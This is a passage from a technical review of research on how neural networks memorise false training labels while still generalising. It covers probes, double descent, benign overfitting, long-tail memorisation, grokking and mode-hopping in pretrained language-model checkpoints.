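Frequency filtering requires knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves. Liu and Lu also tried a method that doesn't require this knowledge. They ranked neurons by the largest contribution each could make to the output, then kept the number of top-ranked neurons that gave the best accuracy on the validation pairs, which all had correct answers. This improved accuracy on new pairs, especially when there was little noise, but much less than filtering did. Filtering the selected neurons afterwards did not close the gap, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule.

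Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, had found a cleaner split on the same kind of task. Their network used the squaring function, and 35% of its training answers were false. It reproduced nearly all the false answers and was close to 100% accurate on new pairs. The neurons fell into two distinct groups according to how wave-like their weights were. When the least wave-like neurons were removed first, the network lost the false answers but stayed accurate on new pairs. Removing the most wave-like ones first had the opposite effect.

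The lower noise probably explains much of the difference, since Liu and Lu's neuron selection also worked best with light noise. Doshi and colleagues' measure also depends on the task. Liu and Lu saw no noticeable improvement when they used it to select neurons in networks trained on modular multiplication, where the solution is not a wave in the original numbers.

In that network, the memorised errors did no harm outside the mislabelled pairs, so removing them could hardly improve its answers on new pairs. Doshi and colleagues also prevented the memorisation by using enough weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. The network then gave the true sums even for the mislabelled training pairs.

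### Correct sums behind memorised answers

*Reason to Rote* examines what happens inside small transformers, trained from scratch on two tasks, when they give a memorised false answer. The first task was to add two numbers between 1000 and 4999. Of the 40,000 training examples, 2,000 had a false answer that differed from the true sum in every digit. The second task was to answer questions about invented people. For example, given sentences stating that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, the model had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had a false answer. Both models learned to reproduce the false answers almost perfectly and also answered new questions almost perfectly.

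The researchers considered two explanations. The model might bypass its reasoning on memorised items and retrieve the stored answer, in which case the correct answer should be undetectable in its activations. Or it might always compute the correct answer and then override it with the stored one.

For addition, they looked for the correct answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token the model would produce if it stopped there. They preferred this to a trained probe because a probe could learn some addition itself. A probe that memorised which first digit usually results from each pair of first digits, such as 8 from 1 and 7, could reach 50% accuracy even if the model had not computed the answer.

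On the memorised items, the activations just before the last of the four layers gave the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the false one about 10%. Always guessing the most common first digit would be right about 22% of the time. After the last layer, the activations gave the correct digit about 0% of the time and the false one about 100%. The same pattern appeared in a model trained from scratch on the addition task with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters.

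For the questions about people, a linear probe found the correct person in over 30% of memorised cases but failed in most of them. Guessing among 20 people would succeed 5% of the time. In a simpler test, the researchers gave the addition model the correct first digit of a memorised sum. It completed the rest of the correct answer almost perfectly, although it had only ever seen the false one.

These results favour the second explanation. The paper's conclusion that memorisation doesn't override reasoning is about the mechanism. The network still carries out the steps that lead to the correct answer, even though its final answer changes.

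### Why the model keeps reasoning

The model could keep reasoning simply because nothing stops it, even if recall doesn't depend on the reasoning. To test this, the researchers removed the step in which the model identifies Drew, which it has to do before it can answer the question about Adam. They trained a linear probe to find this intermediate person in the activations, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. Then they put the edited activations back and let the model finish.

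The deletion substantially reduced the probability of the memorised answers, especially in an early layer, even though a simple lookup from question to false answer wouldn't need Drew. It reduced the probability of correct answers to new questions even more. Tracing the connections behind each kind of answer also showed that those that mattered for correct answers were largely a subset of those that mattered for memorised ones.

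One neuron in the addition model shows how the model stored a wrong answer as a small change to a general-purpose pattern. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, when the true sum is 7564. At an early checkpoint, before the model memorised any false answers, the neuron was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. It kept this general pattern to the end of training, but its activation for this one pair fell from 2.07 to 0.18.

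The researchers then replaced the activations in whole feed-forward layers with those from the early checkpoint. Recall of the false answers fell sharply, and accuracy on new sums reached 100%. This comes close to an ideal removal of memorisation, but it requires a copy of the model from before it memorised anything. Accuracy on new sums also had little room to improve, because it was already nearly perfect.

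### Image classifiers with shuffled labels

The networks studied by Ketha and Ramaswamy do have something to gain, because the false labels badly damage their accuracy on new pictures.

Their first probe works with angles. For each class, it collects the training pictures that carry that label, rightly or wrongly, and records their activations at one layer. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the main directions in which a set of data points varies, then gives a set of perpendicular directions $p^c_1,\dots,p^c_k$ that cover 99% of the variation. Together these span a subspace, the equivalent of a flat plane in many dimensions. For a new picture with activations $x$, the probe chooses the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with $x$, which is the same as choosing

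$$\arg\max_c\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x\cdot p^c_i)^2.$$

This could work even when most labels are false. At a corruption level of 80%, the experimenters redraw each label at random with a probability of 80%. With ten classes, some redrawn labels stay the same by chance, so 72% end up wrong. Among the pictures labelled "3", about 28% are real 3s, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8%. The real 3s are still the largest group, so they can have the most influence on the subspace.

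The table shows accuracy on new pictures, averaged over three training runs. MNIST contains pictures of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| Network and pictures | Network, true labels | Network, 20% corrupted | Probe, 20% corrupted | Network, 80% corrupted | Probe, 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
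| Simple multilayer network, MNIST | 97.9% | 87.4% | 96.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7% | 77.7% | 83.6% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 60.5% | 61.9% | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 67.4% | 67.1% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8% | 28.4% | 38.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 15.9% | 9.7% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

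The gains range from 51 percentage points to nothing. The true class's lead over the other classes in each label group can't fully explain this range. With 100 classes and 80% corruption, the true class makes up about 21% of each label group and every other class less than 1%. That is a much clearer lead than with ten classes, but the probe gained only 1.5 points. Ketha and Ramaswamy write that they don't know why the probe succeeds where it does.

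The reported accuracies also slightly overstate the probe's performance, because they come from whichever layer did best on the test images. The most striking result, 83.4% on MNIST, is weaker evidence than it seems, since the same probe did even better on an untrained network. On CIFAR-100 with 20% label corruption, the probe beat both the network trained on the corrupted labels and the one trained on true labels. Part of its advantage there may be that it classifies from the network's activations better than the network's own last step does, with or without false labels.

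Stopping training early would also have taken less compute and been more accurate than the probe. At its best point in training, the MNIST network scored over 90% even with 80% corruption.

### Giving the network the probe's accuracy

The angle probe squares the activations, so it can pick up information that the network's linear final step could not use. In their second paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore built a linear probe. It describes each class by a single direction $v_c$, the strongest principal component of that class's activations, pointed towards their average. It predicts the class with the largest $v_c\cdot x$.

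The simpler probe often did better than the angle probe, particularly with many false labels, but it did much worse in the early layers of ResNet-18. The paper also tested logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, which learns by reducing its error on the training labels. It was generally less accurate, and in many networks the logistic probe on at least one layer lost accuracy as the network did. The paper suggests that this is because training pushes such a probe to fit the false labels, whereas $v_c$ only summarises where a class's activations lie.

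This probe has the same form as the network's final step, so Ketha and Ramaswamy could replace the final weights with the last hidden layer's directions $v_c$ and set the constants to zero. The edited network makes the same predictions as the probe without further training. Making this edit in the later part of training significantly improved accuracy on new pictures in most of the networks. In several, accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share of labels that were true, which suggests that the networks had stopped reproducing the false ones.

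So in these networks, the earlier layers supported better answers than the final step gave, and the false labels alone were enough to find a better final step. In ResNet-18, however, the last hidden layer held no better information than the output already used, and with low corruption the edit made the network worse. The improvement also did not always last. When Ketha and Ramaswamy made the edit after 40 passes through the data and then continued training on the false labels, accuracy often fell again, and one network ended up worse than if they had left it alone.

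The edit replaces the whole final step, so it can't show that particular memorised pictures were responsible. In a different experiment in the first paper, Ketha and Ramaswamy tested those pictures directly by using the angle probe to relabel the training set. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST with 80% corruption, the probe restored the true label for 72% of the mislabelled pictures. In the simple multilayer network it restored under 8%, even though it labelled most new pictures correctly. That network's activations seem to encode the false labels of the pictures it trained on. In the addition models, by contrast, the correct result was often present even for the memorised items.

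### Does the pattern or the noise come first?

Most research on label noise finds that networks learn general patterns first and memorise exceptions later. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces this finding to experiments by Arpit and colleagues in 2017. Many training methods now rely on this order, treating examples with consistently low error as probably correct.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that after five passes through the data, multilayer networks gave the true label for 96% of the mislabelled training examples at 20% noise, and for 83% at 80% noise. At that point they reproduced at most 3% of the false labels. Memorisation began after 10 to 12 passes, was half complete after about 20, and reached 96% to 98% by the end. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) also found that true labels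 were learned before false ones, in an experiment with 100 examples, 10% of them mislabelled. The addition model in *Reason to Rote* likewise gave correct sums for nearly all the mislabelled pairs before it learned the false ones.

Liu and Lu report the opposite. In their networks, accuracy on false training answers rose earlier than accuracy on correct ones. They trained on the full batch, which means that every weight update used all the training examples at once, and they explain the result by how much each example gains from an update. If $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{false}}$ are the gradients of the total error on the correct and false answers, the average gain per false answer is proportional to

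$$\frac{g_{\text{false}}\cdot(g_{\text{true}}+g_{\text{false}})}{N_{\text{false}}},$$

where $N_{\text{false}}$ is the number of false answers. The formula for correct answers is analogous. Suppose an update reduces the total error by 50 on 900 correct answers and by 10 on 100 false ones. Each false answer then improves by 0.1, and each correct one by only about 0.06. With small batches, a different handful of false answers influences each update, so the advantage shrinks or disappears.

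To show that the effect also occurs outside modular arithmetic, Liu and Lu repeated the test on MNIST with 5% false labels. After one update, the network matched 10.87% of the false labels and 2.86% of the true ones. After the second, it matched 6.47% and 46.29%. This is weak evidence for the effect, because a network that had memorised nothing would match about as many false labels as this one did after the first update. A network that is right on 2.86% of pictures is wrong on 97.14%. If false labels are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, as in the main experiment, a ninth of those wrong guesses will match the false label by chance, or 10.8% of all guesses. The result with 20% false labels, 10.75%, fits the same calculation.

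The effect is real in modular addition, since those networks went on to reproduce all the false answers. But it conflicts less with the earlier research than it first appears. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) had shown in *Grokking* that on small arithmetic tasks, networks can fit the whole training set long before they do better than chance on new problems. They called this delayed generalisation grokking, and Liu and Lu saw it too. Early in training, such a network has no rule and memorises correct and false answers alike. Liu and Lu were therefore comparing how fast networks memorise correct and false answers, whereas the image experiments compare memorising with learning a general pattern.

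The order therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the batch size. Pictures of the same digit look alike, so learning one helps with the others from the start. In modular addition, the network receives 5 and 6 as unrelated symbols and learns how they are related only after long training. Stopping training early keeps an image classifier from memorising false labels, but it would leave a modular-addition network without the rule. With enough regularisation (measures such as weight decay that discourage complicated solutions), Doshi and colleagues' networks went through a further stage. After fitting all the training answers and then learning the rule, they stopped reproducing the false answers, so training accuracy fell from 100% to the share of answers that were correct.

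### What carries over to pretrained models

None of these networks had been pretrained on ordinary text. The largest image classifier had about 40 million parameters, and the half-billion-parameter transformer had been trained only on addition. They were also trained on each false answer far more often than a language model is trained on most of its text. The addition models in *Reason to Rote* went through their data about 600 times, and Liu and Lu's networks 200,000 times.

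The noise is a bigger problem for the comparison, because errors in real text are often not random. The rule still stood out when 80% of the answers were wrong because random errors don't consistently favour any one wrong answer. But if thousands of web pages repeat the same misconception, the model may store it in the same smooth, shared components as the truth. A method that removes irregularities would then leave the misconception in place.

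Every successful extraction also relied on something that is unavailable for most of what a language model does. Frequency filtering requires the mathematical form of the solution, swapping activations requires a checkpoint from before memorisation, and the image probes require a short list of possible answers with many examples of each. An edit based on loss curvature (how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction) has repaired an image model without knowledge of any rule. For pretrained language models, researchers have to rely on general criteria like this, such as the size of a weight component or its effect on the error. Liu and Lu's ranking of neurons was also a general criterion, but it recovered only a small part of a rule that the network had learned almost perfectly.

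## Why does training produce both, and when does memorisation do harm?

In the experiments with label noise, some networks memorised many wrong answers and still did well on new problems, while others lost most of their accuracy. Several theories explain parts of this difference, starting from the fact that training rewards any change that lowers the error on the training data. Learning a rule lowers the error on many examples at once. The remaining error then comes from examples that break the rule, and the network can remove it only by storing those examples. How the network stores them determines whether they affect its answers to new problems.

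### Double descent

According to textbook statistics, a model's error on new cases should follow a U-shaped curve as the model gains parameters. Error falls at first because the model captures more of the real patterns, then rises because it also fits noise in its training sample and carries that noise into its predictions. A model that fits every training example perfectly should therefore have high error on new cases.

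Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the curve continues beyond this point. They trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits. Each model computed $N$ fixed random functions of a picture, known as features, and training adjusted only the weights that combine them. Error on new digits followed the U-shape at first and peaked at $N=10{,}000$, where the model had just enough features to fit every training label but could not classify new digits at all. With more features, error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. The researchers named this pattern double descent, and they call the point where a model can just fit all its training data the interpolation threshold.

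At the threshold, only one set of weights fits all the labels, and its predictions between the training examples can be erratic. Beyond it, many sets of weights fit, and the procedure picked the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. In a simpler example with ten data points, the overall size of the weights was 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the same pattern in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). It also appeared over the course of training, and in some cases more training data made a model worse. This can happen because a model that easily fits 5,000 examples may barely fit 10,000, so the extra data can push it back to the threshold. Morris and colleagues' small transformers did worst on new text at such a threshold, when the training set approached their capacity. According to *On The State of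 Data In Computer Vision* (2021), double descent is most prominent with added label noise and weaker when training stops early. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect back a further three decades and shows it in a linear model, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

### How a model can hide noise

Benign overfitting means fitting every noisy training label while still predicting new cases almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows exactly when this happens in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs.

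Suppose the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and very slightly in a huge number of others. The slight variations give each training example something like a fingerprint. A model can fit an example's noise by putting weight on its fingerprint, and a new input with a different fingerprint hardly activates those weights. Up to constant factors, the noise adds

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R}\right),\qquad R=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

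to the error on new cases. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $k$ is the number of important directions. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances in the unimportant directions, and $R$ is the effective number of those directions, which is a simple count if they all vary equally.

With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 equal unimportant ones, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 10,000 unimportant directions, it is 0.11, so the same noise does more than five times as much damage. The total variance of the inputs must also be small compared with $n$, or the model learns too little of the true pattern.

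Benign overfitting requires demanding conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that it generally fails in regression when the true relationship isn't linear, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) says the theory is far less developed beyond linear regression. The number of input dimensions matters in neural networks too. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, in a simple classification task, noise does lasting harm when inputs have one dimension but becomes harmless when they have many.

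Real networks usually fall between benign and catastrophic overfitting. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to tell animals from vehicles with some labels flipped. When the network fitted every label, its error on new pictures settled above the lowest possible level, even with more training data. They call this tempered overfitting. Networks trained with early stopping were benign, while models at the interpolation threshold were catastrophic, which for a classifier means no better than guessing. So a large network can fit noise and still predict well, but the noise usually raises its error.

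### Equal storage, unequal harm

The amount of noise a model has memorised doesn't determine how much harm the noise does. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compared learning methods that all fit their training labels. In the test task, the correct answer depended on one feature with eight values, and 16 other features were irrelevant. On average, 15% of labels were wrong. The training set had 4,096 examples, and fitting them all required every method to store the same amount of label noise, about 2,400 bits. Their errors on new cases still differed enormously:

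| Method | How it answers a new case | Error above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | Majority vote of examples with the same relevant feature, unless the exact case is in its table | 0.1 points |
| Random forest | Combines many decision trees | 0.5 points |
| Gradient boosting | Adds up trees that correct one another's errors | 6.4 points |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the label of the most similar training example | 12.5 points |
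| Single decision tree | Follows one chain of questions to a stored label | 13.1 points |

Nikolaou distinguishes what a model stores from what it expresses, meaning how much its answers to new cases depend on the particular sample it trained on. To measure expression, imagine retraining the model many times on fresh data. For two possible labels, if the most frequent answer is also the best one, the extra error at input $x$ is

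$$|2\eta(x)-1|\;\pi(x),$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of the first label and $\pi(x)$ is the share of retrainings that give the less frequent answer. If the first label is right 85% of the time and 10% of retrainings give the other one, the model loses 0.7 × 10 = 7 percentage points. One can estimate this instability without any correct answers, by training two copies on separate halves of the data and counting how often they disagree.

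The best method in the table is artificial, since Nikolaou built it to store as much as possible and express almost none of it. But it proves that a model can store every false label and still do almost as well on new cases as it would without them.

### Rules and facts in one network

Most of this theory treats memorised labels as something to tolerate. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) instead requires a network to generalise and memorise, just as an English speaker must know both the rule behind "jumped" and the exception "went".

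In their model, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label follows a hidden rule,

$$y=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{w_\star\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

which multiplies the numbers by fixed weights $w_\star$, adds them up and reports whether the total is positive or negative. With probability $\varepsilon$, the label is a random +1 or −1, which stands for an isolated fact. The learner isn't told which labels are facts, so its training data look exactly like data with label noise. The difference lies in the scoring. The learner must return the stored labels of the facts and also apply the rule to new inputs.

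The results depend on the share of facts $\varepsilon$, the number of training examples per input dimension $\alpha=n/d$, the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty on large weights, and the design of the learner. The main learner is a kernel method, which is equivalent to an extremely wide network whose first layer stays random. It answers by measuring how similar an input is to each training input. Farné and colleagues show that for large $d$ only two numbers in this similarity measure matter, as if it were

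$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^2\,\rho+\mu_\star^2\,\rho^2,$$

where $\rho$ is the overlap between two inputs, equal to 1 if they are identical.

With $d=10{,}000$, the overlap of two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01, so their squared overlap is about 0.0001. When an input is compared with itself, the squared overlap is 1. The second term therefore responds almost only to inputs from the training set, and the learner can use it to store facts with little effect on other inputs. The first term picks up weak similarities, which reveal the rule when there are many examples.

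A purely linear model has no second term, and no choice of $\lambda$ lets it do both jobs well. Wider networks do better, and a wide enough one can recall every fact while still learning much of the rule. With the usual squared error, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on new inputs is

$$\lambda_{\text{best}}=c\,\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2,\qquad\text{where } c=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1,$$

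or zero if this amount is negative.

The room for facts, $\mu_\star^2$, is subtracted from the penalty because, like the penalty, it helps keep the rule-learning part from fitting random labels.

If 10% of the labels are facts, $c$ equals 0.94. A learner with $\mu_\star^2=0.94\,\mu_1^2$ then needs no penalty, because it recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any learner of this type can. If a learner has less room for facts, fitting them all distorts the rule. Suppressing memorisation with a penalty then improves accuracy on new inputs but makes the learner forget some facts. If a learner has more room, it learns the rule less well, and a penalty would only make this worse.

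Mixing in facts also slows learning when data are plentiful. With squared error, four times as much data only halves the error on the rule, whereas an ideal learner would cut it to a quarter. The slower rate holds for every penalty, so even a penalty that makes the model forget the facts doesn't restore the faster one.

Farné and colleagues then tested networks that learn all their layers. The training set had 6,144 pictures. About 4,900 were cats and dogs with correct labels, and 1,228 were cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. After training, they froze everything except the network's last step, which they refitted with different penalties. With random, untrained layers, the last step that was best at telling cats from dogs got many of the cars' assigned labels wrong. With a trained four-layer network, the best last step still gave every car its memorised label.

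This supports the idea that memorisation and generalisation can coexist, but the test was easier than the case the theory describes. The rule never applied to cars, so a network could use their appearance to separate them from the examples the rule did cover. An addition problem with a false answer is harder to separate, because it looks like any other addition problem and its answer directly contradicts the rule.

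### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Memorising single examples can also be necessary for good predictions on new cases. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts by observing that real data contain a few common categories and a long tail of rare ones.

Suppose a model has to learn which of ten regions each village in a country belongs to, and the villages' names give no clue. The training text has 1,000 sentences, and 100 of the villages appear in only one sentence each. On average, each of these 100 villages will be the subject of 0.05% of future questions, so together they account for 5%. A learner that memorises single mentions answers these questions correctly, while one that does not has to guess and is right a tenth of the time, which lowers its overall accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

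Feldman's theorem turns this into a lower bound. In its simplest form, the expected error of any learner is at least

$$\text{best possible error}+\tau\times(\text{expected number of single cases it gets wrong}),\qquad \tau=\frac{\mathbb E[f^2(1-f)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[f(1-f)^{n-1}]}.$$

A single case is a training example whose category appears only once. The frequency of a category is $f$, and $\tau$ is the average frequency of categories that appear exactly once among $n$ examples. In the village example, $\tau$ is 0.0005. Feldman's example has 50,000 categories and 50,000 examples. Its category frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common category is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are single cases, and a learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

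Some of the categories seen once are so rare that they will probably never come up again, so memorising them is useless. But the learner can't tell from one example whether its category is moderately or vanishingly rare, so it has to memorise both kinds. When a category has only one example, the learner also has to memorise its label even though it may be wrong, because that label is still the best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. If there are many other examples, the learner can infer the right label from them, and memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

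The argument applies only when rare cases can't be worked out from the others. This holds for facts about villages, but a model that knows how to add can sum a rare pair of numbers without having memorised the answer. So the theory predicts that suppressing memorisation will damage factual knowledge most, and leaves open whether it would also harm reasoning.

As evidence, Feldman points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting what a model can learn from any one example. In one comparison, models trained this way scored 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographed house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy protection. Privacy methods also hamper learning in other ways, so reduced memorisation may explain only part of the gap.

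*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that models can combine memorised rare features to handle new cases. This makes it harder to remove memorisation selectively. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that self-influence, a close relative of the counterfactual score, can't distinguish useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. Removing everything with a high score would discard both.

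### Memorised exceptions can protect a shortcut

In Feldman's theory, memorisation handles examples that no rule could cover. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a rule exists but memorisation stops the network from learning it.

Their example is a network that has to tell cows from camels. In 90% of the training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, and the network learns the background more easily than the animal. At first it relies on the background, which gives the wrong answer for the remaining 10%. What happens next depends on whether those exceptional pictures have individual details that the network can use to recognise them:

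- Without such details, the only way to fix the remaining errors is to look at the animal. The network learns to do so, and then handles cows on sand correctly even in new pictures.
- With such details, the network memorises the exceptional pictures one by one. Its training error drops to zero, nothing pushes it to learn about the animal, and it goes on judging new pictures by their background.

Bayat and colleagues showed this in a small simulation and proved it for linear models. The simulation is the strongest evidence that memorisation is the cause, because its two runs differ only in the individual details.

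They also developed a training method that gives more weight to examples that a model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. On a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. The new method raised accuracy on the worst combination to 88.1% but lowered the average to 90.4%. It also lowered the memorisation scores, which had been highest for birds on unusual backgrounds. However, two earlier methods for countering shortcuts scored over 90% on the worst combination, so this gain doesn't show that memorisation had caused the original failure.

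This kind of harm is not masking as defined here, because the network has no hidden ability to recognise the animal. Training never required it to develop one. Deleting the memorised pictures from the finished network would leave it relying on the background rule and making more errors, so a remedy has to change training.

Details unique to each example don't always do harm. In a second experiment, Bayat and colleagues trained a model to fit a curve to noisy data. When these details were faint, the model used them to memorise the noise and learned the true curve well. When they were ten times as strong, the model relied on them and learned the curve only partly. Without them, the model had to bend the curve to pass through every noisy point, and its predictions on new cases were very poor.

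### Grokking

In the shortcut example, memorisation stops the model from learning a better rule. This effect can be temporary. In grokking, models trained on modular arithmetic begin to generalise long after they have memorised the training data.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that weight decay causes the late switch from a memorised solution to a general one. A network can contain both a memorising mechanism and a generalising one, each giving the right answers on the training data. The generalising mechanism is slower to learn but more efficient, in that it gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. The memorising mechanism needs more weight for each additional example, while the generalising one needs the same amount however many examples it covers. Once both exist, weight decay shifts the network towards the more efficient one, and the memorised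 solution fades.

Whether a network memorises first depends on speed as well as capacity. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured how long small transformers took to memorise random labels and to learn modular division. Memorisation took roughly $12\,e^{11.1f}$ passes through the data, where $f$ is the share of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. Labels that fill half the capacity would take about 3,100 passes, and labels that fill a tenth would take about 37, so larger models memorise the same data much faster. Small models often learned division without memorising first, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer. Delayed generalisation became consistent at around the size where memorising became faster than learning division.

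*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that, as new text runs out, very long training might benefit language models in a similar way. This extrapolates far beyond these experiments, where one short rule explains all the data. Ordinary text also contains facts that no rule can replace, and the efficiency argument gives no reason for a network to drop them.

### When the theories predict harm

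The first condition is scarce capacity, which forces a network to fit exceptions with the same weights that carry the rule, as at the peak of double descent. That peak is probably not the main worry for language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers compare language models of different sizes, and suggests the way these models are trained as a reason. Language models also have far too little capacity to store all their training text, so they don't reach the point where they fit everything. Scarce capacity could still do harm if memorised passages compete with useful patterns for room during pretraining.

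Noise also does harm when it resembles a real pattern. Suppose annotators label reviews as positive or negative and mistake 40% of the positive ones for negative, but never the reverse. If a certain type of review is truly positive 70% of the time, only 0.7 × 60% = 42% of its labels will say so. A network that learns perfectly from these labels will call such reviews negative. Nikolaou gives the general formula. If false positives occur at rate $\rho_0$ and false negatives at rate $\rho_1$, the true probability at which the learned answer switches to "positive" moves from one half to

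$$\frac{\tfrac12-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

In this example the switch comes at 83%. It would stay at 50% if errors were equally common in both directions. The usual checks also miss errors that are more common in one direction, because models trained on different samples all give the same wrong answer, and test labels with the same bias match it. The network has learned the error as a rule, so a method that removes only memorised exceptions would not correct it.

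Shortcuts are most dangerous when they are easy to learn, usually right, and found in examples with enough individual detail for the model to memorise the exceptions. More data of the same kind may not help. In Bayat and colleagues' theorem, the shortcut's strength must be well above $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the individual details, $d$ is their number, and $m$ is the number of training examples that fit the shortcut. With $\sigma=1$ and $d=10{,}000$, this threshold is 3.3 for 900 such examples and 0.33 for 90,000. A model can therefore come to rely on a weaker shortcut when the dataset is larger but has the same share of exceptions.

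## How can memorised patterns hide an ability in a pretrained model?

In the label noise experiments, researchers added the wrong answers themselves, so they knew which examples were mislabelled. Nobody has that control over the trillions of tokens used to pretrain a language model, so researchers instead write prompts in which a familiar pattern leads to one answer and the task requires another, and record which answer the model gives. If the model follows the pattern even though it can do the task, the pattern is masking an ability.

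### An ability that vanishes and returns

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, May 2026; paper version September 2026) tracked this preference through pretraining. The researchers tested OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. The developers of both families publish their training data and many checkpoints, including hundreds for OLMo 3. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as recommended for their size by the Chinchilla rule, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so the results don't come from a lack of training.

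One of the tests swaps the labels in a classification task. The prompt lists film reviews with the wrong labels, such as "a great movie" labelled negative and "terrible film" labelled positive. The model must then label a review containing the words "a smile on your face". A model that has picked up the swap from the examples answers "negative", while one that relies on its usual association of smiles with praise answers "positive". The real prompts contain 24 to 100 labelled examples and cover eight datasets. Throughout pretraining, the models scored 80% to 100% with the correct labels but kept switching between the two behaviours with swapped labels. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, the small models never rose above 50% with swapped labels, whereas the large ones often followed the swap.

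The "answer+1" test uses correct sums whose answers count upwards: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3. The next question is 68 − 60, where continuing the count gives 4 but subtracting gives 8. In the full version, 32 sums precede the question, so the count leads to 33. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The drop and recovery took place within 40 billion tokens, less than 2% of the training tokens up to that point.

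Wen and colleagues compare the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting wrong one, so random guessing would score about 50%. This checkpoint scored 0% because it consistently gave a higher probability to the next number in the count than to the correct answer.

They call these swings mode-hopping, and found them in all six of their prompt-based tests. Five of the tests have a definite tempting answer:

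| Test | Example | Tempting answer | Correct answer | Source of the temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | A favourable review, after reviews with swapped labels | Positive | Negative | Training |
| Repeated answer | Solve 89 = 73 + a, after equations whose answer is always 83 | 83 | 16 | Prompt |
| Successive answer | 68 − 62, after 32 sums with answers from 1 to 32 | 33 | 6 | Prompt |
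| Plausible claims | "Frogs are reptiles", after claims that are obviously true or false | True | False | Training |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents | Training |

In the sixth, the model is given about 90 harmless facts about a historical figure, such as the name of a pet, and then has to answer questions that require working out who the figure is. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints on new material. In one of these tests, a model learns the distances from "city123" to known cities and then has to identify city123. Success on this test also rose and fell between checkpoints.

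### Measurement error and unstable training

To test whether all scores fluctuate from checkpoint to checkpoint, Wen and colleagues ran the same kind of evaluation on ten ordinary datasets, including sentiment, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. Those scores changed smoothly. The swings occur only when the prompt contains a tempting wrong answer.

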